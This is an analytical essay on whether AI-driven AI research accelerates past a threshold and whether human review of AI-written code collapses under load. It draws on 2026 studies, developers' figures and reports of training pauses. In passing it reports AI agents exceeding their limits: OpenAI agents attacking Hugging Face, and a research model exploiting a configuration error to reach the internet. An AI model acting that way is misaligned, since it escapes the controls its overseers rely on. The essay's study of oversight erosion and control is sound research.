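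Acceleration is hard to judge because it depends on the choice of scale. Progress in chess looks linear in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, but exponential in the odds of winning. Whether a system is at equilibrium does not depend on this choice, because a quantity that is constant on one scale is also constant on the other.

### A ratchet instead of a loop

In Burtsev's scenario with a feedback strength of 3, R rises just above 1 and then falls below it before AGI arrives, but the capability gained in the meantime remains. This resembles hysteresis, because restoring the earlier conditions does not restore the earlier state.

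Capability in Burtsev's model is better described as a ratchet than as a bistable system. A bistable system returns to its earlier state if the parameter goes back far enough, but capability in the model never falls at any value of the parameters. All histories in the model also eventually reach the same frontier, so an early lead disappears. The slow-sweep test that Rabbah and Chow use for hysteresis excludes quantities that only accumulate, and knowledge is close to being one.

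After a fold, policymakers can look for the return threshold. A ratchet has none, so a pause in research keeps knowledge at its current level and cannot lower it. A government could still reduce what AI does by shutting down data centres or withdrawing a model from use, but people would still know how to build it.

### Evidence of acceleration

The industry's recent history is consistent with a steady growth rate. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training computation grows four- to fivefold, the relation that Cunningham and colleagues use implies a rise of 16 to 18 points a year on the Epoch index. Linear growth on this index corresponds to exponential growth in the inputs.

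Developers' own figures suggest that AI's contribution is increasing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, though it has not reached the point where a system can build its successor alone. Cunningham and colleagues collect several such measures:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
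- In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. Claude models from 2025 had managed 50%.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

These figures measure activity or parts of the work. More code, or more computing used to write it, does not necessarily mean faster progress.

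In an outside investigation in November 2026, METR came closer to measuring progress itself. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's range for the overall speed-up was wider, at 1.3 to 3, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

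METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version.

To apply the growth-rate equation to this result, suppose that Anthropic's scores follow the same relation to computation as the Epoch index, and that its training computation kept growing four- to fivefold a year. Algorithmic efficiency must then account for the whole acceleration, so its growth rate would have about tripled. If AI feedback caused all of this and the growth rate has now settled, φ is about 0.7, compared with 0.59 from the earlier calibration and a threshold of 1. The estimate is too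 high if something other than AI contributed, and too low if growth is still speeding up. I do not put much weight on the exact figure, but it suggests that the feedback is strong but not necessarily past the threshold.

Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with another model a few months earlier. Taken literally, this doubling would exceed the 15% threshold if the newer model scored no more than four index points higher. But people tend to overestimate such gains, and research also depends on experiments that need computing time however productive the staff are.

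Forecasts differ widely. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to a straight line, because adding agents and computing power to a problem also adds repetition and waste. The formula n/(1 − φ) helps explain the disagreement, because near the threshold a small difference in φ separates a modest speed-up from one without limit.

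Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI makes progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. The company chose the threshold to decide when to add safeguards, and the dynamics need not change when progress crosses it.

None of this evidence tests for a fold. The steeper line since October 2025 could reflect a single growth rate that rises with AI feedback. In a more informative experiment, part of a company would stop using the strongest models for research while keeping the same staff and computing power. If its rate of progress fell back, that would count against a second stable growth rate.

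### Jumps inside training

Sudden changes do occur while developers train a single model, and some of them involve real folds. A recurrent neural network feeds its output back in as input, so it has equilibria of its own. The smallest example is one unit that repeatedly computes

x → tanh(wx + b)

where w and b are the numbers that training adjusts. With w = 2, there are two stable outputs as long as b is between −0.533 and 0.533. Suppose the unit should produce −0.71 and starts each calculation at −1. As training raises b towards 0.533, the output approaches −0.71. One more small step removes the lower equilibrium, the output moves to 0.99, and the error jumps. Just before the fold, the output becomes extremely sensitive to b, which makes the next training step hard to control. Kenji Doya pointed out in 1992 that training can take recurrent networks through such bifurcations.

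The jump in error need not be hard to reverse, even though this is a fold. Lowering b to 0.5 immediately returns the output to about −0.80, because the unit starts every calculation at −1. Only a network that carried its state from one calculation to the next would stay at the upper equilibrium.

Grokking is a different kind of jump, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often abruptly, learns the general rule. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described it in 2022 in small networks learning arithmetic tables. In one case the network got nearly all its training examples right within a thousand steps, but needed close to a million to do as well on new ones.

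Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel analysed grokking in two-layer networks as a first-order phase transition, the kind that water undergoes when it freezes. In these transitions, two states can exist under the same conditions. Very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it, and a network might likewise keep its memorised solution even when a better one is available.

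That resembles bistability, but the settings usually stay fixed during a grokking run, so no outside parameter carries the network across a fold. The delay could come from slow movement towards the general solution or from a chance escape. To look for a fold, researchers could change the amount of training data in small steps, up and then down, and let the network settle each time. They would have to keep the trained weights from one step to the next, since retraining from scratch would erase the history that hysteresis depends on. If the upward and downward thresholds differed, and still differed under longer training, that would be good evidence of a fold.

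A trained model can also switch abruptly within one answer. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, model how the text generated so far can push a model's internal state across the boundary between acceptable and undesirable output. Their rule correctly predicted whether the switch would come immediately or later in 19 of 21 cases. The model's weights do not change during an answer, and the internal state crosses from one basin to another without any stable state having to disappear.

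None of these jumps is a fold in the progress of the field. The state in a training run is one network's weights or activity, while the state of the field is what all developers together can build, or how fast that is growing. A developer can undo a jump by loading an earlier copy of the network, and other developers' models are unaffected. The field's capability also combines many skills that models acquire at different times, so sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve, just as the average of many lakes can change smoothly when each lake has a different threshold.

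A jump in one run could still matter to everyone if it gave AI a skill whose absence had been holding research back. AI feedback would suddenly strengthen, and the growth rate would start to climb towards a new value. But the cause would be a step in the parameter, which can produce a sharp change even in a system with only one equilibrium.

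## Human oversight of AI

When AI produces more work, people have more to check. Suppose a team reviews code changes that AI has written. Let q be the backlog of changes waiting for review and L the rate at which new ones arrive. As an illustration, take

dq/dt = L − 10q/(1 + q²)

The last term is the rate at which the team clears the backlog. It rises at first, because a team with few changes to review is often idle. It peaks at 5 when q is 1 and then falls, because overloaded reviewers slow down. They might, for instance, lose time switching between half-finished reviews.

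The equilibria are at q = (5 ± √(25 − L²))/L:

| Intake L | Stable backlog | Critical backlog | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 3 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 4.8 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1 (merged) | 1 (merged) | 0 |
| 5.1 | none | none | none |

At an intake of 4, the backlog settles at 0.5. If a holiday or a burst of submissions pushes it above 2, the team clears less than 4 per unit of time and the backlog grows without limit, although the team handled the same intake before. The fold is at an intake of 5, above which even a team that starts with no backlog falls behind permanently.

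At a backlog of 10, the team clears only 0.99 per unit of time, so intake must fall below about 1 before the backlog shrinks. At a backlog of 100, intake must fall below 0.1. The longer managers wait, the further they must cut intake. They could also discard most of the backlog to bring q back below 2, which may lose little if AI can write the discarded changes again.

The fold depends on the assumption that overloaded reviewers get less done in total. If they instead always cleared 5 per unit of time while work was waiting, an intake above 5 would still overwhelm them, but a backlog of 10 would disappear within 10 time units once intake returned to 4. This team would have a capacity limit but no critical backlog beyond which it couldn't recover at normal intake. In an intermediate case, reviewers slow down under load but never below a rate of 2. Intake then has to fall below 2 to clear a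 large backlog, however long managers waited before reducing intake.

### What reviewers do under load

Research on automation gives some reason to expect worse checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because the overseers' own abilities deteriorate. Later researchers warned that people who cannot keep up with an automated system tend to rely on it too much. The fold requires the total amount of careful checking to decrease as the load rises, which neither argument implies.

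*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged into the shared code each month. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of new changes.

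| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that a person reviewed and commented on | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. If reviewers can do only a fixed amount of careful work, doubling their load should halve the share of changes they review carefully, from 39% to about 20%. The observed share was 21%. These figures fit the version with constant reviewing speed, which has no fold, although a written comment is only a crude sign of care.

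The company had a queue for a while in 2025, when the slowest tenth of changes took longer and longer to get through. It then began sending more changes through AI review and automatic approval. The backlog equation leaves out this alternative, which makes an endless queue unlikely but also means that human review can shrink without a visible backlog to alert anyone.

Quality held up on the available measures. The share of changes that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage. Merge rates are weak evidence of quality once approval has become easier, and developers reverse only the mistakes they notice.

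Poor review could also create a reinforcing feedback if the defects it missed came back as more work to review. Bug fixes per developer did grow faster with AI use than changes in general, increasing 2.6-fold compared with 1.8-fold. But after an AI-written change, the likelihood of developers submitting new features rose about as much as the likelihood of them submitting fixes. This suggests that they were busier in general, rather than mostly repairing AI's mistakes.

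Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on other changes. The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code. Multiplying these figures gives a rise in comments per contributor of between zero and about 30%. This rough calculation again suggests that reviewers' total effort has stayed about level while the amount of code to review has multiplied.

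For changes without detectable AI use, the share that someone reviewed stayed near 80% throughout, so counting reviews would have missed most of the decline in attention. Review practices also vary between projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source code, found that most changes people made with AI had no explicit review.

None of these studies deliberately varied the load. Researchers could vary it by giving reviewers different amounts of code with known errors and counting how many errors each person finds per day. If that number levelled off at high loads, reviewers would have a capacity limit, but the trap in the illustration can occur only if the number falls.

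### Oversight that erodes when it falls behind

Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, assume that such a fall does happen. In their theoretical model, oversight has a capacity c, which measures how many kinds of AI behaviour the overseers can tell apart. The need n measures how many kinds the AI actually shows. If n is constant, their equation amounts to

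dc/dt = I − [μ + γσ((n − c)/w)]·c

I is the amount people invest in oversight. Capacity decays at a rate μ even when it meets the need, as staff leave and standards drift. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as capacity drops below the need, and w sets how gradual this rise is. Inadequate capacity therefore decays faster, at a rate of up to μ + γ.

If I = 1.5, μ = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, and the extra erosion switches on sharply, capacity settles at 15 while it meets the need and at 7.5 once it falls short. As AI takes on more varied work and the need rises, capacity stays at 15 until the need passes 15, then drops to 7.5. At a need just above 15, investing slightly more than 1.5 would have kept oversight adequate, but restoring it after the drop requires investing more than 3. Without more investment, capacity recovers only if the need falls below 7.5.

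In general, both states exist when I is between μn and (μ + γ)n. Li and Lu describe the same range using the ratio of the need to the investment, and give the width of the hysteresis window as γn/I.

When the erosion sets in gradually, there is a fold only if γ exceeds a threshold of approximately 4μw/n. If w is a tenth of the need, this approximation gives 0.4μ, and solving the condition numerically gives about 0.48μ, so extra erosion half as fast as ordinary decay would be enough to create a fold. With no extra erosion, capacity has a single equilibrium at I/μ. Capacity can still be too low, but raising the investment restores it along the same path.

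Whether there is a fold depends on the size of γ, which nobody has measured. Li and Lu support the erosion term with an experiment in which training a language model on a narrow task made it misbehave in unrelated ones, but that experiment concerns the models, not the people who oversee them. Bodkin and colleagues quote a more relevant remark by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who says that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research done by models. If people who stop reading code also forget how to read it, as the evidence on individual skill loss suggests they might, γ would be positive. But we can't tell from one researcher's impression whether γ is large enough for a fold.

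Li and Lu state that none of their claims has been verified on a real system, but they do use some data on how many errors reviewers catch. In two trials at medical journals, a single reviewer found about 21% to 30% of the errors. At that rate, it takes 8 to 13 independent reviewers to miss no more than 5%, but 240 code changes from four large open-source projects had about 1.3 reviewers each. By their calculation, these projects need 4.5 to 9.8 times as much review as they get. This ratio would put the projects' oversight well past the point of collapse, yet they still produce widely used software. Either the 5% target is much stricter than such projects need, or the ratio does not measure what the equation requires.

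Li and Lu also assume that the productivity of oversight is constant. They acknowledge that if AI makes checking more productive as it improves, oversight might keep up indefinitely. The software company was already relying on this when it let AI review 84% of its changes. That counts as human oversight only if people can still tell when the AI reviewer is wrong.

### Losing influence without a fold

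People could also lose control gradually, with no threshold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even without a hostile AI or a sudden advance in capability, ordinary incentives could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over work from people.

A simple illustration shows how this differs from a fold. Let h be the share of decisions that people make themselves, and suppose that

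dh/dt = (1 − h) − bh

People take decisions back at a rate of 1 and hand them to AI at a rate b, which rises as AI becomes cheaper and better. Human influence, h, has only one equilibrium, h = 1/(1 + b), which is 91% at b = 0.1, 50% at b = 1 and 10% at b = 9. It falls smoothly as b rises and would return along the same path if b fell. The danger is that b may never fall, because each company or government gains by handing over another decision.

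Early warning signals would be misleading here. The recovery rate is 1 + b, so it rises from 1.1 to 10 as people lose influence. Fluctuations would become smaller and shorter, so an analyst looking for critical slowing down would conclude that the system was becoming more stable.

Some versions of the argument include a threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. This resembles noise-induced tipping from a shrinking basin. A fold could also appear if losing influence made it harder for people to defend the influence they have left, for example because they could no longer pass laws that limit b. Nobody has measured how strong that feedback is.

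*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption, and some developers did interrupt it in 2026.

### Pausing and resuming

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI says its new security standards have come at great cost and have delayed its research.

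In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it tightened its network restrictions and used teams of AI agents to search for other ways out. METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in an earlier review. They had not verified the company's fixes when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared in late October.

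*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment first and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The delay did not follow an incident. Smaller internal research projects have continued, according to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026). This was still the case in early December.

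These episodes show that a developer can stop part of its work within days and resume it under stricter conditions. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that control exists at several levels, and that losing it at a lower level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. OpenAI, for example, failed to contain its agents but could still stop training them.

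However, pausing training does not reduce the work that existing models produce, so in the backlog illustration it stops L from rising but does not lower it. If L is already beyond the fold, the backlog keeps growing during the pause. Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help build its successors, as UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) describes. The wait gives reviewers time to adjust before their load increases, but this helps only if they can then cope with the new load.

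OpenAI's September pause came closest to a test of dependence, because it also stopped internal use of its frontier models. But 11 days is too short to learn much about how skills recover. If they recovered with the same 48-day half-life as they fade in Krakauer's fitted curves, people would have regained about 15% of what they had lost. It would still be useful to know whether staff checked more work by hand during the pause.

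The incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe also limit how much a single company will slow down. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one, but his company settled on 14 days. He argues that only a law can make every developer comply.

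Bodkin and colleagues propose making such pauses depend on human understanding. Independent auditors would ask the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, any release that relied on the research would stop. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, auditing 17 at random would give a 99% chance of catching at least one failing project. The proposal would make intake respond to the state of oversight, a stabilising feedback. In the backlog illustration, a rule that stopped intake whenever the backlog exceeded 1.5 would keep ordinary submissions from pushing the backlog past the critical value of 2. No frontier developer has yet tried such audits.

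Wider dependence on AI remains untested, because the pauses affected a few developers while their customers kept using the models they already had. A software company could run a small test by cutting AI-written changes until each reviewer's load returned to its early-2025 level. If reviewers had only reached a capacity limit, they should go back to commenting on about 39% of changes. If that share stayed well below 39% for months, even with automatic approval switched off, it would be the first field evidence that oversight itself had weakened.
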